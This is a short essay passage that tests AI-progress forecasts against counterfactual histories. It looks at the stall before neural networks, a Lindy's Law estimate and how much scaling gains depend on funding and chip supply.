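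The test relies on judging which histories are plausible, and people can easily imagine histories that could never have happened. It is most useful for identifying the assumptions behind a forecast.

Even with different leaders or more money, hand-written rules would probably have failed, because people would still have been unable to write down everything a translator knows. The long wait for neural networks depended more on when the hardware arrived. If the video-game chips that AlexNet ran on had arrived ten years later, its success probably would have too, so the length of that stall is a poor guide to how long another would last.

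Alexander's use of Lindy's Law also fails, though not badly. If Google had designed the transformer in 2014, his estimate of the median wait for the next advance would be twelve years instead of nine, even if researchers were just as close to finding it.

The gains from larger language models look more robust. Several companies in the United States and China achieved them separately, so the trend would probably have survived without any one company. But it depends on somebody continuing to pay for bigger computers and on factories, many of them in Taiwan, continuing to make the chips. A financial crash or a war could stop the gains even if the approach were sound, and people might then dismiss it the way they dismissed neural networks in the 1970s.
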